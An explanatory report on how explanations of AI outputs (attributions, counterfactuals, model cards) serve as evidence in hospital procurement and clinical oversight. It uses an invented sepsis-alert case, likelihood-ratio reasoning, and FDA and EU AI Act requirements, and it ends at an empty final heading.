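# Explanations of AI outputs as evidence in procurement and clinical oversight

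## What buyers and hospitals mean by an explanation

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that develops ways to give people reasons for an AI model's outputs. It matters in hospitals because many of the models sold to them are black boxes, which turn a patient's readings into a score through more arithmetic than anyone can follow. Examples include neural networks and models that average a thousand decision trees. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient but leaves the decision to them. Hospitals, public buyers and regulators often require suppliers to explain such software, on the theory that staff can supervise it if they can see why it produced an output.

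The word "explanation" can refer to heat maps, lists of weights, one-page leaflets or paragraphs of prose, and how well the theory holds up depends on what the supplier delivers. Here, "explanation output" means anything that a system or its supplier gives as the reason for an output.

### A hospital buys a sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital is buying software to warn its staff of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Every 15 minutes, the software uses each inpatient's latest vital signs and blood results to calculate a score from 0 to 100. A score of 25 or higher alerts a nurse. The draft contract has one line about explanations: "The system shall provide an explanation for each alert."

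One night the software flags a 71-year-old woman two days after bowel surgery and gives her a score of 41. Her heart rate is 112, she is breathing 24 times a minute and her temperature is 38.4 °C. Her lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues run short of oxygen, is 3.1, where a normal result is under 2. These signs could come from sepsis, or from pain and the ordinary inflammation that follows an operation.

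The hospital, patient and supplier are invented, but the design is close to that of a real product, version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, reported that 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

A sepsis tool's sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom it flags in time. A false alarm is an alert for a patient who does not go on to develop sepsis. Lowering the alert threshold catches more patients with sepsis but also produces more false alarms. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied the Epic model at three hospitals around Boston while it ran without sending alerts to staff. At a threshold of 25,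 its sensitivity was 62%, and it flagged about six patients wrongly for each one it flagged correctly. If about 330 patients develop sepsis in 10,000 admissions and the invented tool performs equally well, it will flag about 205 of them, miss about 125, and flag another 1,200 patients who never develop it. A nurse would probably see a higher proportion of false alerts, since the same patient can set off many of them. When Tuttle and colleagues counted every prediction separately, there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

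Results also vary a lot between health systems. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each of four US health systems so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The threshold ranged from 14 to 37, and the share of flagged patients who had sepsis ranged from 13% to 26%.

At the Boston rates, the contract would supply a reason for a wrong alert for about six in every seven flagged patients. It would supply no reason for the 125 missed patients, because the clause covers only alerts. A nurse who reads a sensible-looking reason each time may also begin to accept the alerts too easily. This is automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, listed overreliance among the risks to health in its order admitting a tool called the Sepsis ImmunoScore to the market (FDA, 2024).

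### What the supplier could deliver

The nurse's screen will most likely show a feature attribution, a set of numbers that divides the score among the inputs. For the woman on the surgical ward, it might start at 12, the average score across patients, then add 18 for lactate, 6 for breathing rate, 4 for temperature and 4 for heart rate, and subtract 3 for a normal platelet count, for a total of 41. SHAP, a widely used method, works this way, and the ImmunoScore uses it. The FDA's decision summary, reposted on the consultancy Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* page, includes a sample screen for a patient who scored 92. The screen lists seven readings as raising the risk, beginning with a breathing rate of 63 and a systolic blood pressure of 77, and four as lowering it. One of those four is a white cell count of 11.5, which many laboratories would mark as slightly high. The FDA notes that the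 relation between a reading and the score can be complex, but a nurse cannot tell from the screen whether this entry reflects that complexity or a fault in the system.

For images, the equivalent is a saliency map, a heat map marking the parts of an image said to have influenced the output. The invented tool reads numbers, so it would show a saliency map only if the supplier added a model for chest X-rays. The screen might then show a bright patch over the lower right lung as the reason for suspecting pneumonia, a common cause of sepsis.

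The supplier could instead show similar past cases, such as the five earlier patients whose readings most resembled hers, three of whom had sepsis. This adds information about what happened to other people, which her own chart doesn't contain. Its value depends on who decided what counts as similar, since a surgeon can see two patients as quite different even when they score as similar in the model.

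A counterfactual names a change to the inputs that would have altered the output. Had her lactate been normal, the score would have stayed under 25 and no alert would have fired. This should not be mistaken for medical advice, as an example from Lemaire, Mellouli and Jaquet (2026), in *Temporal Sepsis Modeling*, shows. Their model gave one patient a 99.98% probability of sepsis. They searched for the smallest set of changes that would reverse the prediction and found a path of six steps. One step lowered the patient's minimum temperature from 37.6 °C to 31.3 °C. Another made the blood more acidic, and another raised the oxygen in the inhaled air from 40% to 101%, which is impossible. Nobody would treat a patient that way. Lemaire and colleagues advise users to work out with a clinician which variables may change, which would remove the absurd steps. They also suggest that counterfactuals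 can guide treatment. That is harder to accept, because even a sensible-looking path shows only what would change the model's prediction, and making the same changes in the patient might not treat the sepsis.

Rules are closely related to counterfactuals, but a rule identifies conditions that were enough to keep an alert on, rather than something that would have switched it off. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) generated several rules for a model that predicts when ward patients will deteriorate. One rule had four conditions: lactate above 1.4, breathing rate above 20, heart rate above 92, and the patient receiving more oxygen than room air contains. While those conditions held, changes to the other readings were unlikely to bring the patient out of the high-risk group.

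A language model can also write the reasons in sentences, such as "Fever and rising lactate two days after bowel surgery; consider a leak at the join." These read like a colleague's note but may describe only part of the system. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the University of California San Diego that adds a language model to an existing sepsis predictor. When the predictor's score falls between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searches the clinical notes for signs and symptoms and explains each one it extracts. Separate calculators turn the signs into a ranked list of diagnoses, and the alert fires if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. Above 0.75, the score alone triggers the alert, whatever the language model produces. The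 written explanations therefore account for the reading of the notes but not for the predictor's score.

All of these are post-hoc explanations, which people compute or write for a model they cannot read directly. The hospital could ask instead for an interpretable model, one simple enough to read. The bedside score qSOFA gives one point for a breathing rate of 22 or more, one for a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less and one for confusion, and two or more points are a warning. If the woman on the ward is alert and her systolic pressure is above 100, she scores one, and anyone can see why. But simplicity has drawbacks. The 2026 review *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* lists modest specificity (too many false alarms), variable sensitivity and late warnings among the limits of such scores.

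Lemaire and colleagues think a model can be readable without losing accuracy. On 3,940 intensive care patients, about half of them with sepsis, their readable model ranked patients almost as well as the best opaque models they tried. It uses 98 variables, the most important of which is the lowest carbon dioxide level in the patient's breath during the hours when blood calcium was above 8.075. Each variable makes sense by itself, but a nurse probably couldn't keep all 98 in mind. To explain the model's output for a single patient, the designers resort to Shapley values, the same kind of attribution that SHAP produces for opaque models.

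Last, the supplier could hand over a document about the whole system, often called a model card, which describes the model's purpose, data, tests and limits. In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) designed a one-page version for clinicians called "Model Facts", based on a drug label, and filled it in for a sepsis model. It covers how the model calculates the score, how well it performed and where, and what to use it for. The most practical part is the warnings against using the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. Such a document hardly explains "each alert", but a supplier could put a link to it beside every one. The ImmunoScore screen has such a link, labelled "How does it work and what does it mean?"

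### One alert or the whole model

Researchers call an explanation global if it describes a whole model, as a Model Facts label does, and local if it describes one output, as a counterfactual for a single alert does. Attributions can be either. Lemaire and colleagues compute their global ranking by averaging the absolute values of each variable's local contributions over all the patients in the training data. Lactate could therefore rank first globally but contribute nothing to a particular alert, and the ranking would not show whether a high value raised or lowered the score.

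Some faults are visible only at the global level. Sendak and colleagues recall a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had been sending those patients to intensive care, where the extra care kept them alive. A local explanation that listed asthma as lowering risk would have described the model correctly, but a doctor who relied on it might have sent a patient in danger home. To spot the problem, someone had to look at the pattern across patients and know how the hospitals had treated them.

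Participants in a March 2025 workshop held by the UK medicines and devices regulator (MHRA) matched global explanations to regulators and policymakers and local ones to clinicians, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*. That division seems too neat. The 2026 review *Progress in sepsis prediction models* lists what clinicians must understand to use these models safely, and every item concerns the whole model: whether a stated risk matches the real frequency of sepsis, what trade-offs a threshold involves, and that false alarms are inevitable.

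### Who reads it, and what they have to decide

In *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, Menon, Omar and colleagues (2024) point out that people ask for explanations for several purposes, often without stating which, and that one explanation may not serve them all. They advise policymakers to specify the purpose and ask for evidence, since any rule invites people to do the bare minimum to comply. The hospital's clause specifies neither the purpose of the explanation nor its reader, though at least six people might rely on it.

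| Reader | Decision | What this reader has already |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement panel | Buy this tool, another one or none | Bids, prices, suppliers' test results |
| Regulator | Allow the sale or refuse it, and for which uses | The manufacturer's full submission |
| Clinical safety officer, who answers for the safety of the hospital's software | Where to switch the tool on, at what threshold, and when to switch it off | Local records of alerts and outcomes |
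| Clinician at the bedside | Examine, test, treat or dismiss the alert | The chart, and the patient in the bed |
| Incident investigator | What went wrong with one patient, and what must change | The outcome, the chart, the system's logs |
| Patient | Accept the treatment, question it or complain | Their own symptoms, and what staff tell them |

Different kinds of clinicians can value explanations differently. Brown and colleagues showed attributions, counterfactuals and rules to 39 nurses and physicians. The physicians rated explanations as more important after using them, while the nurses' ratings did not change. The researchers guess that nurses work more by protocol, so an explanation seldom changes what they do next. In the invented hospital, the alert goes to a nurse. Across the whole group, all three kinds of explanation raised self-reported trust in the model, and attributions raised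 it most. But an expert also regarded every case in the study as high risk, so no participant had to decide whether to trust a wrong alert.

Many explanations run into difficulty in the last column of the table. The nurse on the surgical ward can see the fever, the fast pulse and the lactate of 3.1 without any help. If an attribution is faithful, meaning accurate about what produced the score, as well as plausible to the reader, she also learns that the score depended mostly on the lactate. It is much less clear whether this helps her decide whether to call a doctor.

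The panel may learn more from a simple list of the model's inputs. Some sepsis models use clinicians' own actions as inputs. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes a model whose inputs included whether antibiotics had been given and lactate measured, and reports that such inputs improved performance. A score from such a model can rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis, in which case the alert presents the doctor's own suspicion as new information. A buyer could learn of this risk from the list of inputs, but would need a test to learn how much it matters. Wong and colleagues ran such a test on the Epic model. When they counted only the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, accuracy fell slightly. No explanation of a single alert could have given the panel that result. For each item that a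 supplier offers under the clause, the hospital therefore has to ask which readers would learn something from it that they could not otherwise know.

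## When an explanation counts as evidence

A nurse who reads a sensible reason for a sepsis alert will probably feel surer that the patient has sepsis. Whether she should depends on how often the tool gives equally sensible reasons for wrong alerts, which she can't see on the screen. If it gives them as often for wrong alerts as for correct ones, the reason is no evidence that this alert is right, even if it is medically sound.

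Supervisory evidence here means information that should change a supervisor's belief about whether an output is right or a system is fit for use. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio. For explanations, this is the share of right outputs that come with a convincing explanation, divided by the share of wrong outputs that do. If the ratio is 1, a convincing explanation should not change the supervisor's belief that the output is right, and if it is above 1, the explanation should raise that belief. Multiplying the starting odds that the output is right by the ratio gives the new odds, which can be converted back to a probability.

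### How far belief should move

Suppose an AI is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, so the odds that any one output is right are 4 to 1. Its explanations convince readers in 90% of the cases where it is right and 80% of the cases where it is wrong. A convincing explanation therefore multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.80, or 1.125, which raises them to 4.5 to 1. The probability that the output is right rises from 80% to about 82%. Counting cases gives the same result, since readers see convincing explanations for 720 right outputs and 160 wrong ones, and 720 out of 880 is about 82%.

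If only 30% of the wrong outputs came with a convincing explanation, the ratio would be 3. The odds would rise to 12 to 1, or a belief of about 92%, and 60 errors would come with a convincing explanation instead of 160.

| Out of 1,000 cases, 800 of them right | Convincing in 90% of right and 80% of wrong cases | Convincing in 90% of right and 30% of wrong cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs with a convincing reason | 720 | 720 |
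| Wrong outputs with a convincing reason | 160 | 60 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.125 | 3 |
| Belief after a convincing reason | 82% | 92% |
| Belief after an unconvincing reason | 67% | 36% |

False assurance is confidence that rises further than the evidence warrants. Suppose a convincing reason raises a reader's confidence from 80% to 95%. That increase would require a likelihood ratio of 4.75, but the actual ratio is only 1.125. The reader expects about 44 errors among the 880 outputs with convincing reasons, when there are 160. This can happen even if all 880 explanations accurately describe what the model did.

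For the sepsis alert, the nurse should start from a much lower estimate. At the Boston rates, only 15% of the 1,405 flagged patients would have sepsis. A convincing explanation should raise her estimate to 16% if the ratio is 1.125 and to 34% if it is 3. Even with the better explanations, she should think the alert is more likely wrong than right, so they don't settle whether the patient has sepsis. She should still examine the patient, since a one-in-three chance of sepsis is alarming.

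Real counts are more encouraging. *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 150 medical exam questions with images. The model got 95 right and 55 wrong. Health professionals then compared each of its explanations with an expert's, without knowing which was which or whether the model had answered correctly. They judged the model's explanation at least as good as the expert's for 76 of the right answers (80%) and 8 of the wrong ones (15%), a ratio of about 5.5. Such a judgment therefore raises the probability that an answer is right from 63% to about 90%. But the raters had the expert's explanation to compare with the model's, which is close to having the answer key, and a nurse on a ward would not have one.

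The same study shows that an explanation's value as evidence depends on which of its features a reader relies on. Explanations that covered all the evidence for the answer accompanied 75 of the 95 right answers and 4 of the 55 wrong ones, so the rate was nearly 11 times as high for right answers. Explanations that interpreted the image accompanied 80 of the right answers and 51 of the wrong ones, so the rate for right answers was about 0.9 times the rate for wrong ones. A reader who trusted an answer more because its explanation discussed the scan would have been slightly misled.

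How much evidence an explanation provides also depends on who reads it. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* compared physicians across nine specialties and found that those who answered the questions better themselves tended to catch more of the model's flawed rationales, with a rank correlation of about 0.92. So the same explanation can have a likelihood ratio of 3 for a consultant and close to 1 for a new nurse. The people who most need help judging an output may therefore get the least evidence from its explanation.

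### Four claims that people rest on an explanation

People use explanations to support at least four claims: that this output is right (in the sepsis example, that the patient has sepsis), that the model relies on medically sound features, that the tool will work in this hospital, and that someone followed a proper process. An explanation that supports one of these claims can provide no evidence for another.

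The explanation for the woman on the surgical ward attributes 18 of the 41 points in her score to lactate. If that attribution is accurate, it supports the claim about sound features, at least in her case, because doctors also use lactate to judge sepsis. It is much weaker evidence that she has sepsis. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that these methods by default explain the model and not the world. Something outside the model's data may account for her condition. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, give the example of a disease that smoking causes, in a dataset that records age but not smoking. An explanation could include age as the reason for the diagnosis, but never smoking. Similarly, if a long operation raised the woman's lactate and the tool has no input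 for operations, no attribution will list the operation.

A model can also be right for the wrong reasons. Afroogh and colleagues cite sepsis models that turned out to detect patterns in hospital workflow rather than the course of the disease. Such a model could correctly flag the woman because a doctor had already ordered blood cultures, and the claim about sound features would still be false.

Neither claim settles whether the tool will work in this hospital. Among flagged patients, sepsis was twice as common at one of Wong and colleagues' four health systems as at another, and a nurse at either could have read sensible explanations about lactate without learning which of the two she was in. People may also generalise from good performance on one task to tasks nobody has tested, which Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, call the fallacy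 of composition. Their example is a model that detects pneumonia well on chest scans and so gains a reputation for diagnosis in general. Staff used to good explanations of sepsis alerts in adults could likewise assume that the tool works for children.

As for process, if the logs show that every alert came with a reason and that the nurse opened it each time, that is strong evidence that the supplier met the contract clause and that staff did what the hospital asked. But a system with any level of accuracy could produce the same logs. They are useful to an incident investigator for establishing what the nurse saw at the time, but not whether it was a good reason to call a doctor.

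The claims are connected in one respect, because the tool's local performance determines how likely a nurse should think sepsis is before she reads the explanation. If explanations have a likelihood ratio of 3, the same convincing explanation should raise her estimate to about 31% in a hospital where 13% of flagged patients have sepsis, and to about 51% where 26% do.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

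Much of the confusion about explanations comes from conflating faithfulness and plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false explanation of how the model reached it, may be worse off than a judge given no explanation.

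Jacovi and Goldberg invent an example in which an unfaithful explanation helps users. A system marks words in a text as the supposed reasons for its output. It marks random meaningful words when the output is right and random punctuation when the output is wrong. The marks have nothing to do with how the model works, but users will do better with them because they will trust outputs with sensible-looking marks, and those outputs are right. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that any correlation between an explanation's plausibility and the output's accuracy will help users, whether or not the explanation is faithful.

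An explanation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely to be given when the claim is true than when it is false (a likelihood ratio above one). To support the claim that an output is right, an explanation only has to correlate with correct outputs, but to support the claim that the model relies on medically sound features, it has to be faithful, because an unfaithful explanation may list features the model didn't use. If a hospital finds that its nurses make better decisions with explanations, it has therefore learned that the explanations help, but not that the model relies on sound features.

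A hospital cannot establish faithfulness by asking clinicians whether the explanations look right, because clinicians are then rating plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness by eye would not need the explanation. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models. It argues that a plausible rationale shows that the model can write rationales, but does not show whether this one reflects the source of the decision. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

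An explanation can be faithful to the model even when the model's output is wrong. If the woman turns out not to have sepsis, the attribution can still correctly show that the model added 18 points for lactate. Lack and colleagues note that a faithful explanation of a wrong output doesn't ensure that the user will reject the output, and some experiments suggest that clinicians may accept it. A clinician might reject the output if the explanation showed an obvious mistake, such as a breathing rate of 240. But a model can also be wrong when it gives reasonable weight to accurate readings, and then a faithful explanation looks the same as it would if the model were right.

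A model can also give a right answer but cite reasons that didn't produce it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six language models 150 medical exam questions and asked each model to name the clinical concepts behind its answers. They then deleted those concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. The answer changed only 23% of the time. In one question about a newborn, a model cited the baby's unusual facial features but gave the same answer when they were deleted. Its answer changed when the researchers deleted the mention of the baby's heart defect.

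Deleting a concept cited in the explanation changed 21% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so the models scored as less faithful when they were right. This difference should be read cautiously, because a model may use several clues that point to the same diagnosis and keep its answer when one is removed, and easy questions probably contain more such clues. Bolla and colleagues present the score as a measure of how sensitive the output is, not as proof of what happens inside the model. Still, their results do not support using faithfulness to judge whether an answer is right.

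In the remaining case, an explanation is faithful but nobody can judge it. The complete arithmetic of a thousand decision trees is a faithful account of a sepsis score, but a nurse would get nothing from it. She would react the same way to right and wrong alerts, so the ratio would be 1. Afroogh and colleagues see a paradox in that an explanation of a complex model can't be both deep enough to be faithful and simple enough to understand. That seems too strong as a general rule. A statement that the model takes antibiotic orders as an input is true and easy to understand, though it leaves nearly everything out. Jacovi and Goldberg take a more practical view. They expect no explanation of a complex model to be strictly faithful, and propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of similar inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

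### When the explanation comes from the party under review

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an experiment in which researchers asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Many did not notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Their explanations sounded much like those of people whose photographs had not been swapped. The researchers could tell the difference only because they had their own record of the original choice.

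A hospital that relies on a supplier's explanations often has no such record. Šekrst and Geld write about a method for turning a language model's internal states into English sentences, but their condition applies more widely. A check on an explanation must be able to refute it and must rest on something the explanation cannot influence. This is the independence problem, and it can weaken the evidence in several ways when the explanation comes from the system under review or the company that sells it.

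The simplest case is a shared error. If the laboratory has put the woman's name on another patient's blood, the tool calculates her score from the wrong lactate level and then lists that level as the reason. The score and the explanation agree because both rely on the same wrong value. Clinicians could discover the mistake by testing a fresh blood sample, but not by rereading the explanation.

According to Bordt and colleagues, the supplier of an explanation can also choose the method, its settings, the model to explain, and often the reference data with which the patient is compared. Many combinations of these choices are defensible, and they give different reasons for the same output. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet a standard attribution method could give quite different explanations for a patient on whom they agreed. On a breast cancer dataset,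 the explanations for a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those for a classifier trained on random labels. A supplier could therefore choose explanations that make it look good without falsifying anything.

A supplier may unintentionally make explanations useless as evidence by optimising them for plausibility. Suppose it asks nurses to rate each explanation and revises the wording until they are satisfied. If the explanations end up convincing in 95% of cases where the AI is right and 95% of cases where it is wrong, satisfaction will have risen, but the likelihood ratio will have fallen to 1, so a convincing explanation will no longer be evidence that the output is correct.

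Bordt and colleagues think the danger is greatest where the two sides have opposed interests, as when a bank explains why it refused a loan. They treat medical decision support as mostly cooperative, since the company and the doctors both want a tool that works. But the same explanation can be used in situations where their interests differ. Treating the two sides as cooperative is fair at the bedside, less convincing when the company is bidding for a contract, and even less convincing after a patient has died and the company may be liable.

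They advise an outside examiner who can run test cases on the system to ignore the supplier's explanations and study the system's decisions directly. This is good advice for a procurement panel with a technical team, but it doesn't solve the problem for the nurse, who can't run a thousand test cases before deciding about one patient.

Evidence that depends on the supplier can still have some value. A statement against the supplier's own interest, such as a warning that the tool performs poorly in intensive care, deserves more weight than a claim that it performs well, because a supplier has little reason to invent it. Šekrst and Geld also point out that human witnesses earn trust through a track record. They propose reporting known error rates alongside machine-written explanations and applying a stricter standard when a mistake would be more serious. By the same reasoning, a supplier whose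 explanations had passed many outside checks could fairly ask for more trust in the next one.

### The case for a weak signal

In theory, the explanations are still worth having, because a reader who weighs information correctly never does worse, on average, for having more of it. A ratio of 1.125 is better than 1, and a reader who moves from 80% to 82%, and no further, has gained a little.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation computed from a model's inputs and its prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. If explanations help people, it is because people may overlook or misjudge information they already have. That is a good reason for a busy nurse to want one. But if the fever and lactate in the chart have already made her suspect sepsis, and seeing them listed again in the explanation makes her surer,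 she has counted the same evidence twice. This is probably one of the easiest ways to become falsely assured.

Experiments outside medicine show that explanations can help people judge an AI's answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answering law-school admission questions agreed with 89% of an AI's right answers and corrected 48% of its wrong ones when they had its written reasons. When they saw only its answers, they agreed with 63% of the right ones and corrected 28% of the wrong ones. A result that Guo and colleagues reanalysed is harder to interpret. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews became about 10 percentage points more accurate when a heat map highlighted the words that influenced the model's prediction, and about 7 points more accurate when it highlighted words at random. Perhaps any highlighting made them read more carefully,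 or made them rely more on a model that was better at the task than they were. If they were only relying more on the model, the explanations did nothing to help them catch its errors.

To "weigh it correctly", the nurse would also have to know that the ratio is 1.125, not 5. She can't work that out from reading explanations, because she seldom learns at the time which alerts are false. Someone has to count how often the tool's reasons convince staff when it is wrong.

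A small change in belief is useful only if it changes what the nurse does. At a ratio of 1.125, a convincing reason raises the estimated chance of sepsis from 15% to 16%, and no sensible nurse would treat those differently. An unconvincing reason lowers it to about 8%, which might matter. If she dismissed every flagged patient whose reason failed to convince her, she would avoid about 240 false alarms among the 1,405 flagged patients, but she would also send away about 20 people with sepsis.

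## What laws and regulators require

The main US guidance on clinical decision support and the European Union's AI Act both call for suppliers to provide information about their tools, such as inputs, test results and whatever staff need to interpret the outputs. In the US, a supplier that provides enough of this information can sometimes sell its software without regulatory review. Neither the guidance nor the Act calls for suppliers to count how often their explanations convince staff when the tool is wrong.

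### The US exemption for software that clinicians can check

In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Suppliers can sell such software without submitting it to the FDA first. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from January, the agency explains how it reads the law. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

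1. It does not analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single blood result or a practice guideline.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It aims to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

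Criterion 4 covers explanations. The FDA recommends that suppliers meet it by telling clinicians, on the screen or in the labelling, what the tool is for, which patients it suits, which inputs it needs and roughly how the method works. They should also describe the data behind the tool and the results of validation studies, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or varies widely. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and anything unknown, such as a missing or corrupted reading.

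A description of the inputs and method can support the claim that the model relies on medically sound features. The data and validation results come from other hospitals, but they are still evidence about whether the tool will work in this one. Only the patient-specific information is direct evidence about whether a particular output is right. For example, a notice that the latest lactate result is missing gives a nurse a good reason to distrust a low score, and she might not have noticed the gap herself.

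One of the FDA's examples of software that fails criterion 4 is a program that reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. The supplier tells clinicians that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and summarises the algorithm's performance. The FDA would still regulate the software as a device because the supplier has not adequately disclosed the inputs, said whether the development and validation data were independent, or identified the key variables behind each recommendation. This reasoning does not depend on accuracy, so the supplier could sell the same algorithm without FDA review if it disclosed the missing information.

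The legal test also depends only on what the software is intended to do, so a supplier could meet criterion 4 with a screen that clinicians seldom read. The FDA's only comment on whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation in practice is that developers may need to do usability testing "in some cases". Such testing might show that clinicians understand the screen but not whether they notice when a recommendation is wrong.

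### Why sepsis alerts and image analysis do not qualify

The invented hospital's sepsis tool could not use this exemption, however well the supplier explained the tool. The FDA's position is that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations, when users cannot properly consider other information. Its examples of regulated devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a health professional. Such software also fails criterion 3, because an alarm is a specific diagnostic output.

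The FDA can treat otherwise identical software differently depending on how much time there is for a decision. It does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. It does intend to enforce them if the same tool predicts an event in the next 24 hours. So the agency does not rely on explanations to protect patients when staff must act fast, the same situation in which the draft contract asks for an explanation with every alert.

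Criterion 1 excludes image analysis because of the type of data, regardless of how good the explanation is. If the supplier added a model for chest X-rays, even a perfectly faithful saliency map would not exempt it. Software that works from a radiologist's written report can still qualify, since the report counts as medical information. Criterion 1 may also exclude the sepsis tool, because the FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern. The FDA gives the example of software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration.

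### A reviewable basis in place of premarket review

When software meets all four criteria, the regulator does not review it before sale and instead relies on clinicians being able to review its basis. There is a good case for this, since doctors already act on textbooks, guidelines and colleagues' advice that no device regulator has approved. Another FDA example is software that matches patients with end-stage kidney disease to the treatment options in a practice guideline, and shows which facts about the patient met which of the guideline's conditions. A doctor can check the match against the guideline, probably better than a regulator could, because the doctor knows the patient. Premarket review also costs money, and might keep simple tools such as drug interaction warnings off the market. The health secretary can bring a type of software back under device regulation by finding that it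 would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

The objection is that a clinician cannot do the regulator's job. A regulator can demand the study data and examine errors across thousands of patients, while a doctor sees one patient at a time and knows about the tool's performance mostly from what the supplier has written. The guidance allows machine learning and applies the same recommendations however complex the software is. For a learned model, much of the "basis" is then the supplier's own summary of its data and tests, which no outside body need have checked. The evidence is again not independent of the supplier, which also has an incentive to make its software look reviewable because doing so lets it avoid the regulator's review.

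The exemption is easiest to defend when the basis for a recommendation is a source outside the software, such as a published guideline or trial. The FDA seems to recognise this in its example of software that ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. The software fails criterion 4 because clinicians cannot get the full study reports and the software does not identify which studies best match the patient. A learned model may have no comparable source for clinicians to look up.

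### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, usually the supplier, and the deployer, here the hospital. Four articles on AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk are relevant to explanations: *Article 13* on information for deployers, *Article 14* on human oversight, *Article 26* on deployers' duties and *Article 86* on the right to an explanation. The European Commission publishes the current text of each.

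| Article | From whom, to whom | What they must supply | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Supplier to hospital | Instructions covering purpose, tested accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", information for explaining outputs | The tool will work in this hospital; the model relies on sound features |
| 14 | Supplier to the hospital's overseers | A system that staff can interpret, override and stop | This output is right, if the tools help staff to tell |
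| 26 | Hospital to its overseers; hospital to supplier and authorities | Training and support for overseers; reports of risks and serious incidents | Someone followed a proper process; the tool works here, if monitoring measures accuracy |
| 86 | Hospital to the affected person | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Someone followed a proper process |

Article 13 sets stricter requirements for test results than for explanations. The instructions must always state the level of accuracy against which the supplier tested the system, and any known circumstances that might affect it. They must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". On one reading, a supplier whose system produces no explanations has nothing to describe. But Article 13 also requires the system to be transparent enough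 for the hospital to interpret its outputs and use them appropriately, so a supplier could not safely deliver a score with no guidance on what it means.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, because a nurse can know about the bias and still accept a wrong alert. Experiments discussed later in this report test how often clinicians do so. The article also does not specify which interpretation tools a supplier should provide. A supplier could comply with a feature attribution or with a clear guide to what a score of 41 means, and the guide might help the nurse more.

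Article 26 of the EU AI Act could produce better evidence than any explanation, because it requires a hospital to monitor the system in use and suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. The hospital must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. But it must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so if the instructions do not tell it to compare alerts with outcomes, it could record alerts without learning how many were false.

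### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

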